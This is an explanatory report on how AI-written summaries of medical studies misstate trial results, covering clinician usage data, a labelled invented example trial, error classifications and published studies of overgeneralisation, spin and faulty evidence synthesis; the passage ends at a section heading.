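# Errors in AI-Written Medical Summaries: Harm to Clinicians' and Patients' Decisions, Grading of Severity, and Safety Thresholds

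## Medical summaries written by AI and the trial results behind them

AI-written medical summaries are short texts that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces from longer medical documents, such as clinical trial reports, guidelines, web pages and patient records. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients read them before the full document, or instead of it, and may choose a treatment based on them. Some summaries contain errors, but an error harms someone only if a reader believes it and acts on it. Its importance therefore depends on who the reader is, what they have to decide, and what the study behind the summary found.

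### Four products and their readers

OpenEvidence is a clinical evidence tool widely used by health professionals in the United States. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), two members of the University of Toronto's library staff, describe it in *OpenEvidence* as a search aid in which a clinician types a question in ordinary language, adding case details if they help, and receives a written answer with references. One answer may condense several trials, reviews and guidelines, and the clinician must open the references to see the trials themselves. The app is free for American physicians. The Miami Herald reported that they see advertisements, many from drug companies, on about 5% of their questions.

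Search engines also show AI-written summaries to the general public, including people who have not asked for one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, describes Google's version as summaries that the company's Gemini models write from indexed web pages and that Google places, with links, at or near the top of the results. In February 2026, 60% of US adults read such summaries at least sometimes, 30% did not and 10% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, found at about the same time that 68% of US adults had used a search engine to look for health information or advice in the past year, while 32% had used an AI chatbot. Google counted over 2 billion monthly users of its overviews in July 2025, according to its *Q2 earnings call*, and more than 2.5 billion by June 2026, according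 to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). Both counts cover searches on every subject, so they do not measure how many people get medical advice from the overviews. An April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center is a better guide. It found that 79% of US adults were likely to look online for an answer about a symptom or condition, and that nearly two-thirds of that group, or about half of all adults, had seen AI-generated responses.

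Plain-language trial summaries describe a single trial for people without medical training, such as participants, patients considering the treatment, and their families. Trial sponsors, journals and charities publish them, and a language model can draft one from the trial report. Patients can also make one by pasting a paper's abstract into a chatbot. Because each summary is based on one known document, a checker can compare the two directly, which is much harder with an overview that draws on a dozen web pages.

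Summaries of patient records condense one person's medical history instead of research. Clinicians want them because records have become very long. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* quotes Joel Gordon, a family physician and chief medical information officer at UW Health, who compared the size of every chart to *Moby Dick* and pointed out that emergency physicians have minutes to get through one. Patients also read AI accounts of their records. KFF found that 13% of US adults had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to a chatbot for an explanation or advice.

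Most work on the severity of errors has examined summaries of patient records, and its findings do not automatically apply to summaries of research. A record summary that leaves out an allergy endangers one patient, perhaps within the hour. A misleading summary of a trial acts more slowly, by changing what clinicians or patients believe about a drug, but it can affect many people.

### How much clinicians use them

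Physicians have taken up AI summaries of research faster than AI summaries of patient charts. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, 39% of the physicians who answered the question used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. The share using it to summarize patient charts rose from 12% to 28%. In 2026, 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, some of which go home with the patient. The figures are self-reported and come from about 1,300 respondents.

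Patel, Finlayson and colleagues published much larger numbers in October 2026, in *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* in the medical journal JAMA. They analysed 271 million questions sent to OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026 by 952,008 US clinicians whose professional status the company had verified. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users and sent 172.1 million of the questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026); nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and others sent the rest. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports, and the average active user went from 18 questions a month to almost 40. The figures describe American practice, and OpenEvidence left the European Union in spring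 2026.

About a third of the physicians' questions (33.1%) concerned treatment and management, 14.1% concerned drug information, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The researchers calculated these shares from the 38.8 million questions, of the 271 million in total, that they sorted with a language model. If the sorted questions are typical, physicians alone asked the tool about 57 million questions about treatment in two and a half years, and trial results exist to answer such questions. Yet most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or questions in the style of licensing exams (Jeannot, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). Their reliability on the choice of a drug or a dose is therefore much less well known.

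Clinicians also often ask about matters outside their own field, which they know less well. Such questions made up between 35% and 88% of physicians' queries, depending on specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. An emergency physician who asks about a rare cancer drug has good reason to want a summary but is unlikely to spot a mistake in it.

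Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The journal is also tied to the company through a 2025 agreement that lets the platform use the full text of JAMA and its sister journals to inform its answers, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. However, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, with federal funding. The ties to OpenEvidence seem a minor concern for counts of users and questions, though an outsider would need the company's records to check them. The ties would be a serious concern if the paper had rated the answers, but Patel and colleagues measured neither accuracy nor any effect on patients. Their study shows that an error in an answer about treatment would reach a very large audience, but not how many such errors there are.

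### What a trial result consists of

A trial summary has to get several separate pieces of information right, as the following example shows. The trial and the drug are invented, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the example trial, 4,000 adults without kidney disease took either 5 mg of a drug or a placebo (an identical-looking inactive pill) every day for two years. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 people to each group so that the groups would differ only in the pill they took.

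| Outcome over two years | Placebo | Drug | Difference per 1,000 people treated | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (primary outcome) | 160 (8.0%) | 120 (6.0%) | 20 fewer | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) |
| Major bleeding | 20 (1.0%) | 40 (2.0%) | 10 more | 2.00 (1.17 to 3.41) |
| Death from any cause | 80 (4.0%) | 76 (3.8%) | 2 fewer, no clear difference | 0.95 (0.70 to 1.29) |

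The *population* is the kind of person the researchers studied, here adults without kidney disease. The trial gives no direct evidence about people with kidney disease. That gap can be dangerous, because a drug that the kidneys clear may build up when they work poorly. The *comparison* is what the other group received, here a placebo, so the trial does not show whether the drug works better than the one a patient already takes. The comparison also includes the dose and the two-year duration. Nobody in the trial took 10 mg or took the drug for five years.

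The *primary outcome* is the one measure researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment. They have to name it in advance because otherwise they could pick an outcome that looks good only by chance. If a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and counts any result that would arise by luck less than 5% of the time, it should expect to find one false "effect" on average. In the example trial, the primary outcome is a heart attack within two years.

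*Absolute risk* is the share of a group that has the event. In a trial where 8% of people on placebo and 6% of people on the drug had a heart attack, the absolute risk was two percentage points lower on the drug. *Relative risk* is one group's share divided by the other's, here 6/8 = 0.75, so the drug lowered the risk by a quarter. Both statements are correct, but "a quarter fewer heart attacks" sounds much more impressive than "two fewer per hundred people". The relative figure also doesn't show how common heart attacks were without the drug. If the risks had been 0.8% and 0.6%, the relative risk would still be 0.75, but only two people in every thousand would have benefited.

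The *number needed to treat* expresses the absolute difference in risk as a number of patients. It is 1 divided by that difference, here 1/0.02 = 50. Of fifty people like those in the trial, about four would have a heart attack within two years on placebo and about three on the drug. If all fifty took the pill every day for two years, it would prevent about one heart attack, and about forty-six of them would not have had one either way.

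A different 4,000 participants would have produced slightly different numbers, and the *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. Over many repeated trials, 95% of the intervals calculated at the 95% level will contain the true value. The interval for a relative risk is usually calculated using logarithms. The logarithm of the relative risk here, 0.75, is −0.288. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from trial to trial, is √(1/120 − 1/2,000 + 1/160 − 1/2,000) = 0.117. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.516 and −0.059, and converting back from logarithms gives 0.60 and 0.94. The data are therefore compatible with a drug that prevents anywhere from 6% to 40% of heart attacks. A relative risk of 1 would mean no effect, and the whole interval lies below 1, so the trial is fair evidence that the drug does some good.

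The interval for deaths runs from 0.70 to 1.29, so the drug might cut deaths by as much as 30% or raise them by as much as 29%. "No clear difference" is the accurate description. The result supports neither "the drug saves lives" nor "the drug has no effect on deaths".

Deciding on a treatment requires comparing its *harms*, or unwanted effects, with its benefits on the same scale. Major bleeding rose from 1% to 2%, one extra case per 100 people treated. If 1,000 people took the drug for two years, there would be about 20 fewer heart attacks and 10 more major bleeds. Many patients would accept that trade-off, but someone who has had a bleeding ulcer might well refuse it, and could not make that choice without knowing the increase in bleeding.

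### Faithfulness, hallucination and omission

The *source* of a summary is the document it should represent, such as a trial report, an abstract or a patient record. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the summary and its source, whether or not the source is correct. A faithful summary of the example trial might read, "In adults without kidney disease, 5 mg a day for two years reduced heart attacks from 8% to 6% compared with placebo and raised major bleeding from 1% to 2%, with no clear difference in deaths."

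A *hallucination* is a statement in a summary that its source does not support. "The drug also prevented strokes" would be one, since the example trial has no results on strokes. Even if the sentence were true because another trial had found fewer strokes with the drug, it would still be a hallucination in a summary of this trial.

An *omission* is relevant information in the source that the summary leaves out. Every summary leaves out most of its source, and what counts as relevant depends on the reader and the decision. For example, a summary can leave out the colour of the pill, but anyone thinking of taking or prescribing the drug needs the bleeding figures. To find hallucinations, a checker searches the source for support for each statement in the summary. To find omissions, the checker first lists what matters in the source and then looks for each item in the summary. A reader who has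 only the summary can do neither, and an omission leaves no odd-looking claim to make that reader suspicious. Summaries can also misstate the source more subtly, for example by extending a conclusion to patients who were not studied.

References help with this less than they appear to. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts, examined all 4,979 citations it returned, and confirmed none as fabricated. But they checked only whether the references existed and what kind they were, not whether the cited papers supported the claims. In an editorial accompanying the JAMA study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn, by Jeannot's account, that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the paper correctly or that the finding applies to the patient in question.

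A summary can be faithful to its source and still mislead readers if the source is bad. Suppose the abstract of the example trial mentioned the 25% reduction in heart attacks but left the bleeding for a table deep in the full report. A model that received only the abstract could summarise it without error, and the reader would never learn about the bleeding. A claim that a system is faithful therefore means little unless one knows which document the checkers compared its summaries with. Search overviews are more exposed to this problem because they may draw on a press release or news story that has already distorted the trial. The trial itself can also be too small, badly run, or overtaken by later research.

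Developers have begun to grade sources for this reason. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature launched in July 2026 that rates medical literature with GRADE, an established framework for judging how far to trust a body of evidence. A clinician could tell from a low grade that an accurately summarised trial is weak. But the grade applies to the research, so a summary of an excellent trial can still lack the bleeding figures.

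## The ways a summary can misstate a trial result

An incorrect summary of a trial can lead a prescriber to choose the wrong dose, treat the wrong patient or misjudge the balance of benefit and harm. Some errors contradict the trial report, while others, which are harder to catch, are true statements that lead the reader to a false conclusion.

### Wrong sentences about the example trial

A summary can misstate the dose, as in "In adults without kidney disease, 50 mg a day for two years reduced heart attacks from 8% to 6%," when nobody in the trial took more than 5 mg a day. A prescriber would conclude that researchers had tested 50 mg and found it worthwhile, but the bleeding seen at 5 mg gives little idea of the bleeding at ten times that dose. The error is at least easy to find, because anyone who opens the trial report will see the right dose.

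If a trial found that a drug raised major bleeding from 1% to 2%, a summary that says "The drug reduced major bleeding from 2% to 1%" has the right figures in the wrong order. A prescriber would think the drug a good choice for someone who has had a bleeding ulcer, when such a patient has more reason than most to avoid it. Both numbers are plausible, so a reader without the trial report has no reason to doubt the sentence.

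"The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter" is true, but it could persuade a prescriber to treat people who have little to gain. In patients with a tenth of the trial participants' heart attack risk, treating 1,000 people would prevent only two heart attacks and might still cause ten extra major bleeds, so most doctors would not prescribe it. It is even more misleading to give the benefit as a relative change and the harm as an absolute one, as in "the drug cut heart attacks by 25% and caused major bleeding in one extra patient per 100". Both figures are accurate, but the benefit looks far larger than it is. On the relative scale, heart attacks fell by 25% and major bleeds rose by 100%.

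"Fewer patients died on the drug" is also literally true, since 76 people died on the drug and 80 on placebo, but a prescriber would conclude from it that the drug saves lives. If the drug had no effect on deaths, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more deaths in about three out of four trials of this size.

A summary that leaves out the bleeding might read, "In adults without kidney disease, 5 mg a day for two years reduced heart attacks from 8% to 6% compared with placebo, with no clear difference in deaths." Every word is correct, but a prescriber would conclude that the drug has no serious drawback. The mention of deaths reinforces that impression because it suggests that the writer has already covered safety.

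A summary overgeneralises when its conclusion is broader than the source allows. For example, a trial might find that adults without kidney disease who took 5 mg of a drug a day had fewer heart attacks. If the summary leaves out "without kidney disease", a prescriber would take the result to cover patients with kidney disease, for whom the drug may be dangerous.

Writing "Adults at risk of a heart attack should take 5 mg a day" turns a finding into a recommendation. The trial measured what happened to two groups of people. A recommendation also requires weighing the bleeding against the heart attacks, comparing the drug with the alternatives and considering what patients want. A prescriber would assume that someone, perhaps a guideline committee, had done this.

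A summary can describe a real study accurately and still not answer the question. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug works better than the one a patient already takes. The system replies, "Yes. In a randomised trial of 4,000 adults, it reduced heart attacks by a quarter," and links to the trial. The trial result is correct, but the trial compared the drug with placebo, not with the patient's current drug. A doctor who relies on the answer might take the patient off a better drug.

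### An early classification of these errors

There was no standard vocabulary for errors of this kind in 2023, so Tang, Sun and colleagues devised one in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*. They had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT write four-sentence summaries of 53 Cochrane systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the eligible studies on a medical question. The models received all or part of each review's abstract, without the authors' conclusions. The study therefore tested summaries of evidence that experts had already combined, not of single trials. Six specialists, one for each field of medicine, rated the summaries and explained their low marks, and the researchers sorted those explanations into three classes.

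A *fabricated error* is a statement that nothing in the source supports or refutes. One summary of a review included the claim that exercise could improve satisfaction and quality of life in people with chronic neck pain, though neither outcome appeared in the review's abstract. A claim that the example trial's drug prevents strokes would be another fabricated error.

A *misinterpretation error* misstates the conclusion or its certainty. In a *contradiction*, the summary disagrees with its source. For example, one summary called certain antipsychotics effective against psychosis in dementia, although the review had found a negligible effect. In a *certainty illusion*, the summary overstates or understates the certainty of the evidence. One review had moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure inside the brain's arteries to drug treatment raised the short-term risk of stroke and death,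 but the summary called that evidence low quality. A doctor who read it might have taken the danger less seriously.

A summary makes an *attribute error* when it invents, omits or misstates a detail of the patients, treatment, comparison or outcome. For example, one summary didn't specify which type of dementia the review covered, and so extended the review's conclusion to people with other types.

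This scheme sorts errors by how a statement differs from its source, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the statement is. One summary gave the number of trials in a review as four when it was two, and the specialists saw no risk of harm. Writing 50 mg for 5 mg is an error of the same class, but it could be dangerous. Tang and colleagues traced potential harm mainly to misinterpretation and missing information. They found no harmful attribute errors, but they had only 53 reviews and one specialist per field, so this is weak evidence that such errors are safe. The models are also long out of date, so the classes are now more useful than the results.

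The specialists rated completeness separately, so the three classes do not cover missing information. Several of the wrong sentences about the example trial therefore do not clearly fit any class, as the table shows.

| Misstatement of the example trial | Closest class in the scheme of Tang and colleagues | Would comparing each sentence with the trial report expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Attribute error | Yes |
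| Bleeding fell instead of rising | Misinterpretation (contradiction) | Yes |
| "A quarter fewer heart attacks", with no absolute figures | None | No, the sentence is true |
| "Fewer patients died" | Misinterpretation (certainty illusion) | Only if the checker considers the confidence interval |
| Bleeding left out | None (missing information) | No, there is no sentence to check |
| "Without kidney disease" left out | Attribute error | Only if the checker compares the populations |
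| "Adults should take" | None | Only if the checker treats advice as a claim that needs support |
| Placebo trial offered as proof that the drug beats another | None | Only if the checker also sees the question |

### Errors that pass a check of single sentences

Automated checkers usually break a summary into small factual statements and compare each one with the source, so they catch a wrong dose but not an omission.

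Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate two scores in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* *Factual precision* is, roughly, the share of a summary's statements that the reference document supports, with a penalty for contradictions. *Factual recall* is the share of the important facts in the reference that the summary covers. Suppose an expert lists six facts that a summary of the example trial must contain: the population, the dose and duration, the comparison, and the results for heart attacks, bleeding and deaths. A summary that correctly reports all of these except bleeding has a precision of 5/5, or 100%, and a recall of 5/6, or 83%. Leaving out deaths instead would give the same scores. Because recall doesn't measure how much a missing fact matters, researchers also grade the severity of errors.

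A checker can miss an overstated claim when its citation is real and relevant. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for attaching such a citation to a claim stronger than the cited passage justifies. In one of the paper's examples, an answer made a claim about patients with status epilepticus in general, but the passage it cited described a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a dangerously prolonged seizure. A check only for whether the claim has a relevant source would pass this answer.

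One study tested whether AI checkers notice overstated claims, using 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cited the same passage, but one was accurate and the other slightly too strong. The overstated claim might turn an association into a cause, "may" into "will", a subgroup into everyone, an old finding into a current one, or a range into an exact number. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how well the passage supported each claim. When asked an ordinary question about support, the models failed to score the accurate claim above the overstated one in 47% of cases. When the instructions told them to consider the strength of the claim, the figure fell to 24.5%. The pairs were written to be difficult and many had nothing to do with medicine, so these figures are not error rates for medical checkers. But the improvement suggests that some of the failures came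 from how the question was worded, which developers can easily change.

### Where the errors come from

Some distortion is in the abstract before a model reads it. *Spin* is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a breast cancer trial whose main result showed no clear difference between two treatments (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The published abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other. Researchers rewrote the abstract to remove the spin, and their version concluded that treatment A was "not more effective". Both conclusions describe the same numbers, but a model asked for a short summary will probably repeat whichever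 conclusion it is given.

Researchers tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin and 30 matching versions without it. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, spin had raised human experts' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It raised every model's ratings by more than that. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three of the models rated the treatments based on those summaries. They rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the summarized abstract contained spin. The size of that gap depended more on which model did the rating than on which wrote the summary, so it is a poor measure of how much the spin would influence a human reader. The models were also older, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin correctly 97% of the time when asked directly, but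 spin still affected its ratings.

A summary based only on the abstract can mislead even when the abstract is accurate, because details such as the exclusion of people with kidney disease may appear only in the methods section. Some systems rarely open the full paper. Jung and colleagues found that DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, used about 93% of its tool calls to search for short excerpts from papers and only 0.4% to open full pages. But giving a model more text doesn't always make its summary more accurate. Tang and colleagues found that ChatGPT made more factual errors when it received nearly the whole abstract than when it received only the objectives and main results. Later models handle long documents much better, so that result may no longer hold.

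Shortening a trial result removes qualifiers, which makes the claim broader. The faithful summary of the example trial begins "In adults without kidney disease, 5 mg a day for two years reduced heart attacks". Without the population, dose and duration, and with the verb in the present tense, this becomes "The drug reduces heart attacks." Plain-language summaries are especially prone to this error because a writer who wants simple sentences will cut qualifiers first. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023), people with medical training examined GPT-3's summaries of 100 trials. The summaries more often left the patients, treatments or outcomes too vague than got them wrong.

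A model may also fill a gap with something plausible. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Clinical Evidence Summarization Needs to Ensure Trustworthiness*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that a model asked to summarise ten studies, only eight of them publicly accessible, will speculate about the other two. They also warn that a model may rely on its training instead of the document it is summarising. If similar drugs prevent strokes, for example, the model may add stroke prevention to its summary of a trial that never measured strokes. They did not test these claims in an experiment, but Jung and colleagues later found something similar in the working logs of AI research agents, which contained precise effect sizes and risk reductions that appeared in none of the sources the agents had retrieved.

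Systems that search for their own sources can retrieve the wrong study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case about olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug. The question concerns patients whose first course of chemotherapy has worked, but the misleading study had good results in patients whose cancer had come back. Because the drug, the disease and the direction of the result all match, a search engine is likely to rank the study highly.

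Finding relevant studies seems to be easier than choosing among them. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests AI agents on 422 published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies. The top 200 search results contained 91.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included, but the best complete system selected only 51.2% of them. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs closely and found errors in searching or choosing sources in 6, and errors in writing the conclusion in 18. A better search engine would therefore not fix most of these failures.

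The study may also be outdated or retracted (withdrawn by the journal, often because of serious errors or fraud). Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly said the article had not been retracted. A system with web access could check an article's status, but only if its developers make it do so. Outdated research is harder to screen out because no notice marks it as outdated. Some of the agents in the logs read older studies when newer and better ones were available.

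A model that follows its source closely has little protection against a bad one. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, reversed the factual claims in the abstracts of real studies and asked seven models to write conclusions from them. All seven produced coherent, false conclusions that were faithful to the documents they had. These scored about 1 out of 5 for agreement with the real conclusions, compared with 2.6 to 3.2 when the abstracts were genuine. Training models to overrule their sources would be risky, because that is also how unsupported claims about strokes get into a summary. Checking the sources before giving them to the model seems safer.

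### Combining trials that disagree

Answering a clinical question often means combining the results of several trials, and a system can describe each trial correctly and still get the overall answer wrong.

Suppose researchers had run three trials instead of the single example trial, each half its size, with 1,000 people per group, 80 heart attacks on placebo and 60 on the drug. The relative risk in each trial is still 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.04. Because the interval includes 1, each abstract would report no statistically significant difference. A model that lists findings might write, "Three trials tested the drug, and none found a significant reduction in heart attacks." That sentence is true, but a prescriber would conclude from it that the drug doesn't work.

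A meta-analysis would reach the opposite conclusion. It averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise trials. These three are equally precise, so the average is still 0.75, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of √3, from 0.165 to 0.095, and the pooled interval runs from 0.62 to 0.90. Together, the three "negative" trials are stronger evidence for the drug than the original example trial, whose interval ran from 0.60 to 0.94.

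Jung and colleagues asked o3-deep-research, a research agent from OpenAI, about surgery for bleeding in the brain. Its answer was that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery, and it named two of the trials. The Cochrane review, however, concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as an error about the direction of the effect. But the answer may well be accurate about the two trials it named, in which case checking it against those papers would not have exposed the problem.

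A summary can also mislead by giving only the pooled result of several trials. *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019) discusses a Cochrane comparison of chemotherapy regimens and their effect on leukopaenia, a shortage of white blood cells. The pooled relative risk from 28 studies was 1.07, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.17, and the reviewers reported no overall difference. But with 95% confidence, the risk was higher in at least ten of the studies and lower in at least three. A doctor who read only "no difference" might think the regimens are interchangeable, even though the choice may matter a great deal for particular drugs or patients. A good summary would give both the pooled result and the disagreement among the studies.

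A summary of several trials also has to reflect how good they are. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, cite a review of ibuprofen for children with migraine. Both trials in the review reported that the drug worked. The reviewers were much more cautious. They called the evidence low quality and noted that the trials were small and showed little about side effects. A summary that said only "Two trials found ibuprofen effective" would omit these limitations.

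Early models were poor at combining the results of several trials. DeYoung and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4 and found that their output changed too much when the documents were reordered and too little when the balance of positive and negative results changed. Shaib and colleagues found that the individual studies supported most of GPT-3's multi-trial summaries, but more than half of the summaries disagreed with the reviewers' conclusions, and the summaries tended to favour the treatment. Models have improved greatly since then, but in 2026 Jung and colleagues still found that they frequently contradicted Cochrane reviews.

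Even a current model can count one trial twice. A trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of side effects, and Krishna and colleagues tested whether models treat these as separate trials. In one case, they gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial, the model chose correctly all ten times. But when asked in a separate conversation to judge the combined evidence, it counted a second paper from the first trial as independent confirmation all five times.

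Double counting a trial makes its result look more certain than it is. If a system pooled two papers from the example trial as though they were separate trials with identical results, the interval for heart attacks would narrow from 0.60–0.94 to 0.64–0.88, even though the data included no extra patients. Simply telling the system to group papers by trial may prevent this. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four runs out of five without that instruction and in none with it.

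## Experiments on how often models misstate medical studies

Published error rates for AI summaries of medical studies range from almost zero to 73%. Researchers tested different models and defined errors differently, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what they counted as an error.

### Conclusions broader than the abstract

The largest experiment concerns overgeneralisation. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals. The other 600 were of 100 full reports of clinical studies, for which NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, had already published expert summaries.

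The researchers marked a text as generalised if any of its statements about results was a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. A *generic* describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim presents what happened in one study as what happens in general. A recommendation tells someone to act. "The drug reduces heart attacks" is both a generic and a present-tense claim. The researchers counted an overgeneralisation if the summary used any of the three forms and the source used none.

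Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Most models' summaries of the 100 abstracts contained many more, as these results for four of the newer models show.

| Model | Generalised summaries out of 100, simple request | Generalised summaries out of 100, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
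| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report most differences as odds ratios, which can look larger than the same differences in percentages. The odds of an event are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. The odds were 20/80, or 0.25, for the medical abstracts and 65/35, or 1.86, for ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The odds therefore rose more than sevenfold, although the number of texts with the event only about tripled.

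The same caution applies to the study's best-known result. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries of full articles as in the Journal Watch summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If a fifth of the expert summaries had generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did, or 2.7 times as many. The odds ratio also depends heavily on which models were tested. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its developer interface and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model.

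*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. However, only 400 summaries used a temperature of 0, and many chatbot websites do not let users change this setting.

When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request (1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it. Length may be a simpler explanation. One broad sentence is enough to mark a whole summary as generalised, so a prompt that led models to write more would also give them more chances to overgeneralise. The analysis did not adjust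 for length.

More specific instructions can help a great deal. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter for doctors that uses OpenAI models to summarise trial abstracts. When the prompt was simply to summarise the abstract, 44.8% of 96 summaries gave the correct sample size, 75.8% the correct comparison groups and 84.4% the correct primary outcome. A second prompt, which listed the facts to report and told the model to leave out anything the abstract did not state, raised these figures to 85.4%, 94.7% and 92.7%. Missing facts counted as wrong, so much of the gain probably came from the model including facts it would otherwise have left out.

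### Whether broader wording is a mistake

Peters and Chin-Yee's rates measure how often summaries depart from the source's wording. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this makes the results hard to interpret. He argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are written to be brief and defensible, while readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. A study that uses the abstract as its standard will therefore count reasonable inferences as errors along with real exaggerations.

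The study's own examples partly support him. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That change of tense would probably not hurt anyone. But Llama 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that two specific weekly doses had worked better than placebo over 26 weeks. A prescriber who read only the summary would not learn the doses, the duration or the comparison with placebo, and would be told that the drug was safe, which the original conclusion did not say. The study counts both changes as overgeneralisations.

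Grawitch is less convincing when he treats the abstract as an especially cautious standard. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. If an abstract overstates a result, a summary that matches it will too. The Journal Watch experts also wrote for readers who wanted to know what a study meant, yet their summaries did not generalise significantly more often than the original articles. The choice of baseline cannot explain why Llama 3.3 generalised so much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since both summarised the same abstracts.

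In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording changes how widely readers think a finding applies. They showed 432 people 18 real conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each person saw some as generics ("statins reduce the risk"), some in the past tense, and some hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. On average, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. These averages include 100 sets of ratings by ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Psychologists and biomedical researchers adjusted their ratings for the past tense more than laypeople did, so keeping a study's past tense in a summary may protect professionals from overgeneralizing more than it protects patients.

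The rewording is therefore not harmless, but the effect was modest, a third of a point, and the experiment measured impressions rather than treatment decisions. In the same experiment, when asked how to word a statistically significant finding of medium size, 6% of people chose the generic statement, whereas ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. Most people (64%) chose "this study suggests", which was also DeepSeek's most common choice.

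*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the 2025 study, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The objection does rule out this popular reading of the results. The 73% comes from one model, Llama 3.3, with one prompt, and it measures how often the model's conclusions were broader than the abstract's. Nobody has established how many of those broader conclusions were inaccurate.

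### Abstracts that already exaggerate

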